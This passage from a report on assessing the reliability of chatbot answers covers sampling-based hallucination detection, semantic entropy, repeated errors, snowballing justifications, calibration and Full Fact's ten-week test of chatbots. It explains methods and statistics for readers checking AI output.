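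2. It writes 20 more texts from the same prompt at a temperature of 1.
3. For each sentence in the first text, a model judges whether each of the 20 others supports it.
4. Each "yes" counts as 0, each "no" as 1 and anything else as 0.5, and the average is the sentence's score.

If 15 of the 20 texts don't support a sentence, its score is 0.75, which suggests that the model made the sentence up. The reasoning is that a model tends to repeat facts it has learned, but when it doesn't know the facts, it invents different details each time.

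The researchers tested this on 238 passages, mostly about individual people, that text-davinci-003 had written in the style of Wikipedia. Human annotators found errors in 73% of the 1,908 sentences. The researchers then ranked the sentences by score. Averaged over all cut-offs, 93% of the sentences above the cut-off contained errors, compared with 73% for a random ranking. When they reversed the ranking to look for accurate sentences, an average of 67% of those above the cut-off were accurate, compared with 27% at random. So the method helped to find both inaccurate and accurate sentences, but on average about a third of the sentences it passed as accurate contained an error.

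The method worked better with an outside source. Replacing the 20 samples with the first paragraph of the real Wikipedia article raised the figure for accurate sentences from 67% to 73%. The correlation between the method's scores and the annotators' scores for whole passages rose from 0.78 to 0.86. Using four samples instead of 20 lowered that correlation only slightly, from 0.78 to 0.76.

One weakness is that the method counts omissions as disagreement. If most of the other texts leave out a true but minor detail, the method will treat it as a likely invention. A person comparing texts by eye should distinguish between a claim that other samples contradict and one that they don't mention.

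### Grouping answers by meaning

Short answers can differ in wording and still agree. "Paris" and "It's Paris" are the same answer to a question about the capital of France, but a program that compares strings would count them as two. The method that Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested deals with this by grouping answers by meaning before measuring how much they vary:

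1. Sample about ten answers to the question.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each one entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be true as well.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, a measure of how widely the answers are spread.

Answers are grouped strictly, because two answers share a group only if each entails the other. An answer that a television service launched on 1 October 1998 entails that it launched in 1998, but not the reverse. The two answers therefore go in different groups, even though they don't conflict. In one of the researchers' examples, this made a correct answer look unreliable.

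If $n_i$ of $N$ answers fall into group $i$, the semantic entropy is

$$H=-\sum_i \frac{n_i}{N}\ln\frac{n_i}{N}$$

For ten answers in groups of 6, 3 and 1, this gives

$$H=-(0.6\ln0.6+0.3\ln0.3+0.1\ln0.1)\approx0.31+0.36+0.23=0.90$$

Entropy is measured in nats here because the formula uses natural logarithms. It is 0 if all ten answers mean the same thing and 2.30 if they all mean something different. For a yes/no question it can't exceed 0.69, the value for an even split, so 0.6 is close to the maximum for a yes/no question but far below it for an open one. The formula doesn't account for which answer is correct, so the entropy is 0.90 whether the correct answer came up six times, once, or not at all.

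Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy with six open models on five sets of questions. They scored it by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and the maximum is 1. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, while entropy calculated without grouping answers by meaning averaged 0.69.

For longer texts, they had GPT-4 write biographies of 21 people and split them into 150 claims. For each claim, a model wrote questions that the claim would answer, and GPT-4 gave three new answers to each question. Asking about each claim directly avoids counting a claim's absence from another text as disagreement, though it takes many more requests. This method detected false claims better than asking the model whether a claim was likely to be true.

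The researchers designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, when they asked a model what the cancer drug sotorasib targets, it sometimes named the right variant of a protein and sometimes a different one. Confabulations don't include errors that a model makes every time, such as a common misconception learned from its training data. In a University of Oxford press release (2024), Farquhar said, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

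### Errors that a model repeats

How serious this gap is depends on how many errors models repeat consistently. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, counted these errors in nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They compared each model's greedy answer with 15 sampled answers, and called an error self-consistent if all 16 answers meant the same thing. Larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, but far fewer errors of other kinds. If this pattern continues, repeated sampling will miss a growing share of models' errors as the models improve.

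Semantic entropy scored between 0.82 and 0.92 on questions where the errors varied, and between 0.36 and 0.54 on self-consistent errors. The low scores follow largely from the definition of self-consistent errors, since the researchers had selected errors that don't vary. A score below 0.5 means that the wrong answers looked more certain than the right ones, which is possible because some right answers varied.

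Their temperature of 0.5 also affects the count. If a model gives a wrong answer 80% of the time and the right one 20% of the time at a temperature of 1, all fifteen runs would be wrong 4% of the time at that temperature and 40% of the time at 0.5. Some errors that appear in every run at a low temperature would therefore appear in only some runs at a higher one.

There is evidence that models often give the right answer a noticeable chance even when they get the question wrong. *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) examines the point in a sentence where a model settles on one answer, in nine Qwen and Llama models. In its first results, the correct concept still had a probability of at least 20% at that point in 16% to 47% of wrong outputs, depending on the model. If that choice decides the answer, a 20% probability means that ten runs would include the correct answer at least once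 about 89% of the time. Someone reading the runs would see that the answers differed, although a vote would often still pick the wrong one. In the remaining wrong outputs, which were the majority for every model, the correct concept had a lower probability, so repetition would reveal it less often.

Asking a different model is a better way to find a repeated error. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same mistake on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated a mistake. On the rest, its answers would have given the user a reason to check. A second model can't show which answer is right, though, and it will sometimes disagree with a correct one. Agreement between models is weaker evidence of correctness on a yes/no question, because two models that are both wrong must give the same answer.

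The newest test suggests that agreement is a poor guide for some recent models. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) evaluated four models, including GPT-5.4, on seven sets of tasks. For GPT-5.4, semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.62, far below the 0.79 from 2024 and in several cases no better than chance. For 39% to 99% of wrong answers, depending on the set of tasks, all the samples for the question ended up in one group.

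Some of this failure may come from how Pawar and colleagues formed the groups. They converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and grouped answers whose numbers were similar enough, instead of testing for mutual entailment. Two sentences that differ only in an amount of money can look almost identical by this method. A second measure, which used the same similarities without sorting answers into groups, scored 0.75 instead of 0.49 on summaries of financial texts and 0.77 instead of 0.50 on reading handwritten cheques. The answers to those tasks must have varied in small ways that the grouping missed. On the other five sets, the second measure scored only between 0.54 and 0.67, so the variation there really was a poor guide to which answers were wrong.

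### Ten verdicts on each of 719 hypotheses

Repeated errors also explain the results of a widely reported test of ChatGPT. For *Unstable Intelligence*, Cicek, Ulu and colleagues (2025) asked it whether 719 hypotheses from marketing and management articles were true or false. They asked about each hypothesis ten times and counted an answer as correct if it matched the article's finding. They used GPT-3.5 in mid-2024 and GPT-5 mini in mid-2025. Neither was a frontier model, since OpenAI had released GPT-4 long before the first test, and GPT-5 mini is a smaller version of GPT-5.

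| Result | GPT-3.5 (2024) | GPT-5 mini (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 76.5% | 80.0% |
| Hypotheses judged correctly in all ten runs | 66.3% | 72.9% |
| Hypotheses judged wrongly in all ten runs | 13.9% | 13.9% |
| Correct answers on unsupported hypotheses | 13.6% | 16.4% |

Press reports disagree about what the figure of 72.9% measures. According to SciTechDaily, ChatGPT "produced consistent results for only about 73% of the cases". The Brighter Side of News' *Scientists are rethinking how much we can trust ChatGPT* describes it as the share of hypotheses that ChatGPT judged correctly all ten times, which matches the paper. ChatGPT was also consistent on the 13.9% of hypotheses that it judged incorrectly all ten times, so the total share of consistent verdicts is 86.8%, which the paper reports separately as its measure of consistency.

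GPT-5 mini changed its verdict on 13.2% of the hypotheses and was wrong every time on 13.9%. Asking the same question repeatedly would therefore have missed about half of the hypotheses that the model ever misjudged, because its answers to them never changed.

When all ten of GPT-5 mini's verdicts on a hypothesis agreed, they were right in 72.9 cases out of 86.8, or 84%. The remaining correct answers came from hypotheses with mixed verdicts, which implies that about 54% of the answers on those hypotheses were correct. Agreement was therefore some evidence of correctness, though about one unanimous verdict in six was wrong, and mixed verdicts were a good reason to ignore the model.

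Voting would have helped very little. Cicek and colleagues report that GPT-5 mini was right in three or fewer of its ten runs on 17.9% of the hypotheses. The majority answer would have been wrong on all of those, so it could have been right on at most 82.1%, compared with 80% for a single run.

Most of the errors came from a strong tendency to answer "true". GPT-5 mini recognised only 16.4% of the unsupported hypotheses, yet its overall accuracy was 80%, which is possible only if most of the hypotheses were supported. The paper doesn't state how many were, but its figures set a minimum. If $s$ is the share of supported hypotheses and $a$ the model's accuracy on them, then

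$$0.80=s\,a+0.164\,(1-s)$$

Since $a$ can't be more than 1, $s$ must be at least 76%. A program that always answered "true" would therefore have scored at least 76%, about the same as GPT-3.5. It would also have matched or beaten GPT-5 mini, unless GPT-5 mini was right about more than 96% of the supported hypotheses.

This means the model performed worse than the researchers' adjustment suggests. They reduce the 80% to 60% to allow for guessing, assuming that a guess is right half the time. But on these hypotheses, guessing "true" every time would be right much more often than that. If half of the hypotheses had been unsupported, GPT-5 mini would have scored at most 58%, the average of a perfect score on the supported ones and its 16.4% on the unsupported ones.

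The model's tendency to answer "true" could also explain two findings that the researchers attribute to its reasoning. Out of ten runs, it averaged 9.29 correct answers on hypotheses that one thing affects another through a third, but only 7.35 on hypotheses that an effect depends on circumstances. The researchers conclude that it struggles with conditional reasoning. However, a model that nearly always answers "true" will score higher on whichever type has more supported hypotheses, and the paper doesn't compare how often each type was supported. The researchers also found that scores for individual hypotheses were strongly correlated between the two years (0.77), and infer that the model's reasoning had hardly changed. But two very different models would show a similar correlation if both usually answered "true", because they would be right and wrong about the same hypotheses.

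An answer that doesn't match an article's finding isn't always wrong, because a study can miss an effect that exists or find one that doesn't. Cicek and colleagues acknowledge that they can't verify the findings. This uncertainty affects the count of wrong answers, but not how often the model said "true".

### Measuring what agreement is worth

For a yes/no question, the value of ten identical answers depends on how often the model would give them if they were right and how often if they were wrong. For ten yes-answers, the odds that yes is correct are

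$$\frac{P(\text{correct answer is yes})}{P(\text{correct answer is no})}\times\frac{P(\text{ten yes-answers}\mid\text{yes is correct})}{P(\text{ten yes-answers}\mid\text{no is correct})}$$

The first fraction describes the questions and the second describes the model. If a model answers yes all ten times to every question, the second fraction is 1 and its agreement is no evidence that its answers are correct.

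An evaluator can estimate the second fraction by asking the model similar questions with known answers, including many whose answer is no. Suppose a model biased toward answering yes gives these results.

| Ten runs of a question | When yes is correct | When no is correct |
|---|---|---|
| All yes | 90% | 60% |
| All no | 1% | 15% |
| Mixed | 9% | 25% |

If yes and no are equally likely to be correct, then when the model answers yes ten times, it is right 60% of the time, which is little better than a coin toss. When it answers no ten times, it is right 94% of the time, because it almost never does so when the correct answer is yes. Agreement on no therefore deserves much more trust than agreement on yes, and an average over both would hide this difference.

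How often unanimous answers are right also depends on the questions the model is asked. If yes is correct for 80% of them, the same model's unanimous yes-answers are right 86% of the time. The model is no better at telling which questions should get a yes, since always answering yes would be right 80% of the time. A business that tests hypotheses it already believes in might see similar accuracy and conclude that the model's agreement is dependable, even though the model may also answer yes unanimously when a hypothesis is false.

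The test questions need to resemble the real ones in difficulty and subject, and there must be enough of them. If a model gives unanimous answers to 30 test questions and all are right, its unanimous answers could still be wrong up to about 10% of the time, by the same calculation used for identical runs.

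## Judging a single answer from its text

Often a reader has only one answer and can't get another. A colleague may have pasted it into a report, or the company may have replaced the model that wrote it. The reader then can't count how many answers reach each verdict, and has to judge this one from its text alone.

### What one answer leaves open

The text of a single answer doesn't show how often the model would give a different verdict. By the calculation used earlier for identical runs, a single "yes" is compatible with a model that answers "no" up to 95% of the time. Sound reasoning in the answer doesn't rule this out. In the test on legal questions, an expert found nothing wrong with one model's answers even though they favoured opposite parties.

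A pasted answer also omits what came before it. The question may have been leading, or the user may have objected to an earlier answer until the model changed it. Whoever supplied the answer may still have the exact question, the rest of the conversation, the date and the model's name, so it is worth asking for them.

The more of an answer's argument a reader can check, the less they need to know about the model. If a model says that 91 isn't prime because 7 × 13 = 91, a reader can do the multiplication and confirm that the answer is right, even if the model called 91 prime in nine other runs.

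### Taking an answer apart

A reader can work through an answer in five steps:

1. Find the verdict and restate it as a plain sentence.
2. Split the rest into separate claims, each of which could be true or false on its own.
3. Look for claims that contradict the verdict or one another.
4. Check the claims against something outside the text, starting with those the verdict depends on.
5. Treat everything else as unverified.

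Suppose someone asked whether 1900 was a leap year and a model gave this invented answer:

> Yes, 1900 was a leap year. Leap years divide evenly by 4, and 1900 ÷ 4 = 475. Years that end in 00 must also divide evenly by 400. Pope Gregory XIII introduced this rule in 1582, and Britain adopted it in 1752. Several London newspapers printed the wrong date that spring.

The verdict is that 1900 was a leap year. The rest of the answer contains six claims.

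| Claim | Where to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Leap years divide evenly by 4 | An encyclopedia | True |
| 1900 ÷ 4 = 475 | A calculator | True |
| Years that end in 00 must also divide evenly by 400 | An encyclopedia | True |
| Gregory XIII introduced the rule in 1582 | An encyclopedia | True |
| Britain adopted it in 1752 | An encyclopedia | True |
| Several London newspapers printed the wrong date | Newspaper archives | Unverified |

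The contradiction appears only when the reader applies the third claim to 1900. Dividing 1900 by 400 gives 4.75, so by the answer's own rule 1900 was not a leap year.

A contradiction shows that at least one of the conflicting statements is false, but not which one. Here the encyclopedia confirms the rule, so the verdict is wrong. A reader who couldn't look up the rule should treat the verdict as unverified, because switching to the opposite verdict would mean trusting what the same text says about the rule.

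Five of the six claims are true, but the verdict is false. Dates and names are often the easiest details to look up, but the verdict in this answer doesn't depend on them. Someone who checked only 1582 and 1752 would have found both correct and might have trusted the rest. If a reason given for a verdict is false, the verdict loses that support but may still be right.

A reader learns much more from finding a contradiction than from finding none. Suppose a model gives 800 right answers and 200 wrong ones, and that 16 of the right answers and 40 of the wrong ones contain a visible contradiction. Answers with a contradiction are right 29% of the time (16 out of 56). Answers without one are right 83% of the time, which is only slightly better than the 80% for all answers.

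Some false answers contain no sign of error that the third step would catch. In April 2026, Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper, and the summary stated that the paper had proved that poetry boosts memory by 27%. Illingworth had co-written the paper, which analysed poems from workshops with two community groups, did not look at memory and contained no such figure (*AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper*, 2026). He thinks an exact number like 27% makes a sentence feel checked, and that he would not have noticed the error in someone else's paper. To guard against such errors, he asks for the original source every time, which takes him about two minutes. The reader then has to open that source, because a model can attach an invented finding to a real paper.

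### Why one text can contradict itself

Once a model has begun an answer with "Yes", it can't go back and change that word, and the rest of the answer has to continue from it. People who write "yes" usually go on to give reasons for it, so supporting claims become more probable, whether or not they are true. What the model has learned about the subject also affects the probabilities, and can lead it to state a fact that refutes the "yes". The rest of the answer may therefore support the "yes", retract it, or contradict it without retracting it.

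*Why and How LLMs Hallucinate* (2025) describes the first of these effects in terms of association. Words already in the text strengthen the model's link to certain continuations. For example, a mention of "Lion King" strengthens the link to "Elton John". A false premise or a repeated wrong answer can strengthen the link to a false continuation in the same way.

When a model reasons before it answers, a verdict at the top of the answer may be the conclusion of reasoning that the reader can't see. The explanation that follows the verdict may differ from that reasoning.

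*Fake (AI) News*, a Status-Q blog post about a study of AI assistants by European broadcasters, mentions a contradiction that a reader could catch without outside knowledge. Some time after Pope Leo's election, Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as the current pope and noted in the same answer that he was dead. A reader could tell from this answer that Francis was no longer pope, but not who had replaced him.

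Other answers don't contradict themselves but still contain a clue that they may be wrong. For Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date*, a reporter asked Claude for the newest flagship Claude model. It named Claude Opus 5 as the newest one available to the public, then mentioned a newer tier that included Claude Fable 5.1. Fable 5.1 was already out, so the answer was wrong. Its two statements would be compatible if the public couldn't yet use the newer models, and the answer said that one of them was not broadly available. But because it mentioned the newer tier, a reader could look up whether those models had been released.

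When a model justifies its initial answer, its text may contain no contradiction. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) studied this by giving GPT-4 and that year's ChatGPT 1,500 yes/no questions they had written. The questions were about whether a number is prime, whether a US senator had represented a given state and attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. GPT-4's first token was "Yes" or "No" 95.7% of the time, and ChatGPT's 98.4%. None of these questions is easy to answer in one step, and GPT-4 got 16.6% right and ChatGPT 39.9%.

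When the models gave a wrong verdict, they always went on to justify it. GPT-4 answered that 9677 is not prime and explained that 13 × 745 = 9677, though the product is actually 9685. When the researchers asked in a new session whether 13 is a factor of 9677, GPT-4 answered correctly. GPT-4 rejected 87% of its own false claims when they were presented separately, and ChatGPT rejected 67%. The researchers call this snowballing, because one early error leads to others that the model would not otherwise make. The explanation about 9677 is consistent with the verdict, so a reader could find the error only by doing the calculation.

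The prime-number test may exaggerate both results because every number in it was prime. A model that tended to answer "no" would score badly however much arithmetic it knew. Any factor it then proposed was wrong, so answering "no" again would make it look good at recognising its mistakes. Including composite numbers could have distinguished this tendency from real recognition.

Asking the models to think step by step before answering removed all the errors on the senator questions and left error rates of at most 10% on the primes and 30% on the flights. Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 hardly changed the results. About 95% of the wrong answers GPT-4 still gave after reasoning step by step contained a false claim that it could reject when asked about it separately. An explanation therefore deserves the same checks whether it comes before or after the verdict.

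A widely quoted figure for self-contradiction is based on comparing pairs of sentences generated separately about the same fact, rather than sentences within one text. In *Self-contradictory Hallucinations of Large Language Models*, Mündler, He and colleagues (2023) had four models write short encyclopedia entries. For each sentence, they gave the model the preceding text and asked it for another sentence about the same fact. For example, ChatGPT first wrote that the computer scientist William T. Freeman was born on 15 August 1955, and then that he was born in 1960. According to Wikipedia, he was born in 1957.

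The researchers found contradictions this way for 17.7% of ChatGPT's sentences. Across the four models, the rate ranged from 15.7% (GPT-4) to 22.9% (Vicuna-13B). But a reader of the finished entry would have seen only the first birth date. These rates measure how often a second attempt at a sentence conflicted with the first, which is closer to a test of stability.

Two of their other results do help a reader who has only one text. When two of ChatGPT's sentences conflicted, both were false 63.1% of the time, so choosing the more convincing one is a poor way to resolve the conflict. The researchers also could not settle 35.2% of ChatGPT's contradictions using Wikipedia or a web search, so even a careful reader will have to leave some claims unverified.

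A reader can also ask a model to look for contradictions. Mündler and colleagues gave ChatGPT pairs of its own sentences. It found 83% of the contradictions, and about 84% of the pairs it flagged were contradictory. The researchers had already paired the sentences, however. Finding two conflicting sentences several paragraphs apart is harder, and they left that problem for later work.

*Reliability Scales Inversely* (Chakrabarti, 2026) provides newer evidence on how errors spread. It checked the individual claims in long factual answers from 11 open models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters. In the smallest Qwen3 model, a claim was 1.08 times as likely to be unsupported after an unsupported claim as after a supported one. In the 8-billion-parameter version, it was 1.71 times as likely. The larger model made fewer errors after a supported claim (29%, compared with 74% for the smallest model),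 but these figures imply that it made errors about half the time after an unsupported one.

The paper's title overstates its results. On one set of questions, the smallest Qwen3 model's error rate rose from 63% at the start of an answer to about 72% at the end, a relative increase of 13.9%. The largest model's rose from 11% to about 28%, a relative increase of 152.8%. The largest model's answers got worse faster, but they were still much more accurate at the end than the smallest model's were at the start.

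Some of this clustering could arise because a model knows less about certain parts of a topic. Chakrabarti found the pattern even within answers that mixed supported and unsupported claims, so the topic as a whole is a less likely cause. Whichever cause is responsible, if one claim is false, the claims that follow it need checking first, and the end of a long answer generally needs more checking than the beginning.

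### What a confident tone is worth

When a model writes "I'm 95% sure", it samples those words like any others, and the figure may not match the probability it assigned to its answer. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 90% of the answers it gives with 90% stated confidence are right. Checking calibration requires many answers already known to be right or wrong, so it can't be judged from a single answer.

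Confident wording is evidence that an answer is correct only if the model uses it more often when it is right than when it is wrong. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and sounds certain in 95% of its right answers and 90% of its wrong ones. Its certain-sounding answers are then right 81% of the time, barely more than its answers overall, while its hedged answers are right only 67% of the time. A reader therefore learns more from this model's hedges, which are a reason to check the answer, than from its confidence.

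Recent tests suggest that readers can't judge an answer's accuracy by its tone or polish. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports on a May 2026 study by Forum AI, a company that evaluates chatbots. Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions about the news. Nearly 36% of all answers about elections, and almost 52% of Grok's, contained at least one factual error. Forum AI also found that the most professional-looking answers, with the strongest-looking citations, were the most likely to contain buried errors.

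Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so these figures depend on how well that model detects errors. Length may also explain part of the finding about professional-looking answers, because longer, more detailed answers contain more claims and so are more likely to include an error, even if each claim is just as accurate. If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with five claims contains an error 14% of the time, and an answer with twenty claims does 46% of the time.

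A short answer isn't necessarily more reliable. The Open Data Institute, a British research organisation, tested models on questions about UK public services. Models that received examples to follow gave shorter, less accurate answers.

A plausible-sounding answer is also only weak evidence that the answer is correct. MRS's *Inaccuracies of generative AI based search tools for extracting data* describes a small experiment in which several chatbots answered a question about UK statistics. All the answers were within the expected range and sounded authoritative, but few were correct.

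Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in *What large language models know and what people think they know* that people trusted longer explanations more, even when the extra length did not make the answers more accurate. Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services* reports that people also tend to follow wrong advice from automated systems, either because they overlook signs of error or because they think the system's judgement is better than their own.

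A model's uncertainty can also fall quickly after a mistake. Chakrabarti found that the spread of the next-token probabilities rose sharply at the first unsupported claim but halved within one token. The gap between the model's probabilities and those of a stronger model took three to five tokens to halve. These results concern probabilities, not the confidence expressed in the text, but they help explain why a text can continue smoothly after an invented fact. Even semantic entropy, which needs repeated answers, was about 30% lower for later unsupported claims in a series than for the first.

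### The same 22 questions for ten weeks

A test by Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, shows how much a reader can miss by seeing only one answer. *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* reports the first results of the test, in which Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested subjects such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's staff scored the answers by hand on five criteria.

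| Criterion | What an answer should do |
|---|---|
| Factuality | Make accurate claims and represent the evidence correctly |
| Transparency | Express uncertainty, cite good sources and separate fact from opinion |
| Timeliness | Use current information and recognise when it may be out of date |
| Consistency | Stay materially the same over time and across wordings |
| Civic responsibility | Treat democratic questions in a balanced way and avoid spreading misinformation |

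The fourth criterion combines what this report calls stability and consistency, because it covers both repeated and reworded questions.

The chatbots were accurate and reliable on many questions, and none repeated the main false claims about the more sensitive subjects. Full Fact found clearly inconsistent answers in only a handful of cases, including one in which a model abandoned a coherent answer. A reader would notice an incoherent answer, so the more troublesome cases are those in which the answers differ from day to day but each one looks complete.

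TRT Haber's *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the project, names the chatbots as Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok. One of its examples is the question of when England last won a major football trophy. Several of the chatbots answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

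England's women did win the same championship in 2022, so the wrong answer could consist entirely of true claims about that victory. Someone who asked on only one of those days would not have seen a contradiction. The mistake is in the word "last", and a list of recent champions would have exposed it.

Statements with words such as "last", "current" or "newest" are worth checking separately, because they can become false while the model stays the same. On 15 September, DeepSeek still named Keir Starmer as prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the current weekly payment for asylum seekers, although it had risen to £9.95 in June 2025. Asking again might not have revealed the error, because the chatbot could have repeated the old figure.

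Whether a claim is correct can depend on place as well as time. Full Fact also found that several models gave a single answer to questions where the rules differ between England, Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. Such an answer may be correct for only some readers, so anyone who splits an answer into claims should note where each one applies.

In another example from TRT Haber, the question was how many migrants had reached the UK in small boats in the first half of 2026. Most of the models gave correct figures, but on 4 August Gemini gave 12,210. The fact-checkers worked out that it had subtracted the 2,316 arrivals in July from 14,526, the total up to 1 August. The subtraction is correct, but the result still includes the arrivals on 1 August. A reader would have had to compare the dates each total covered with the dates in the question to find that mistake.
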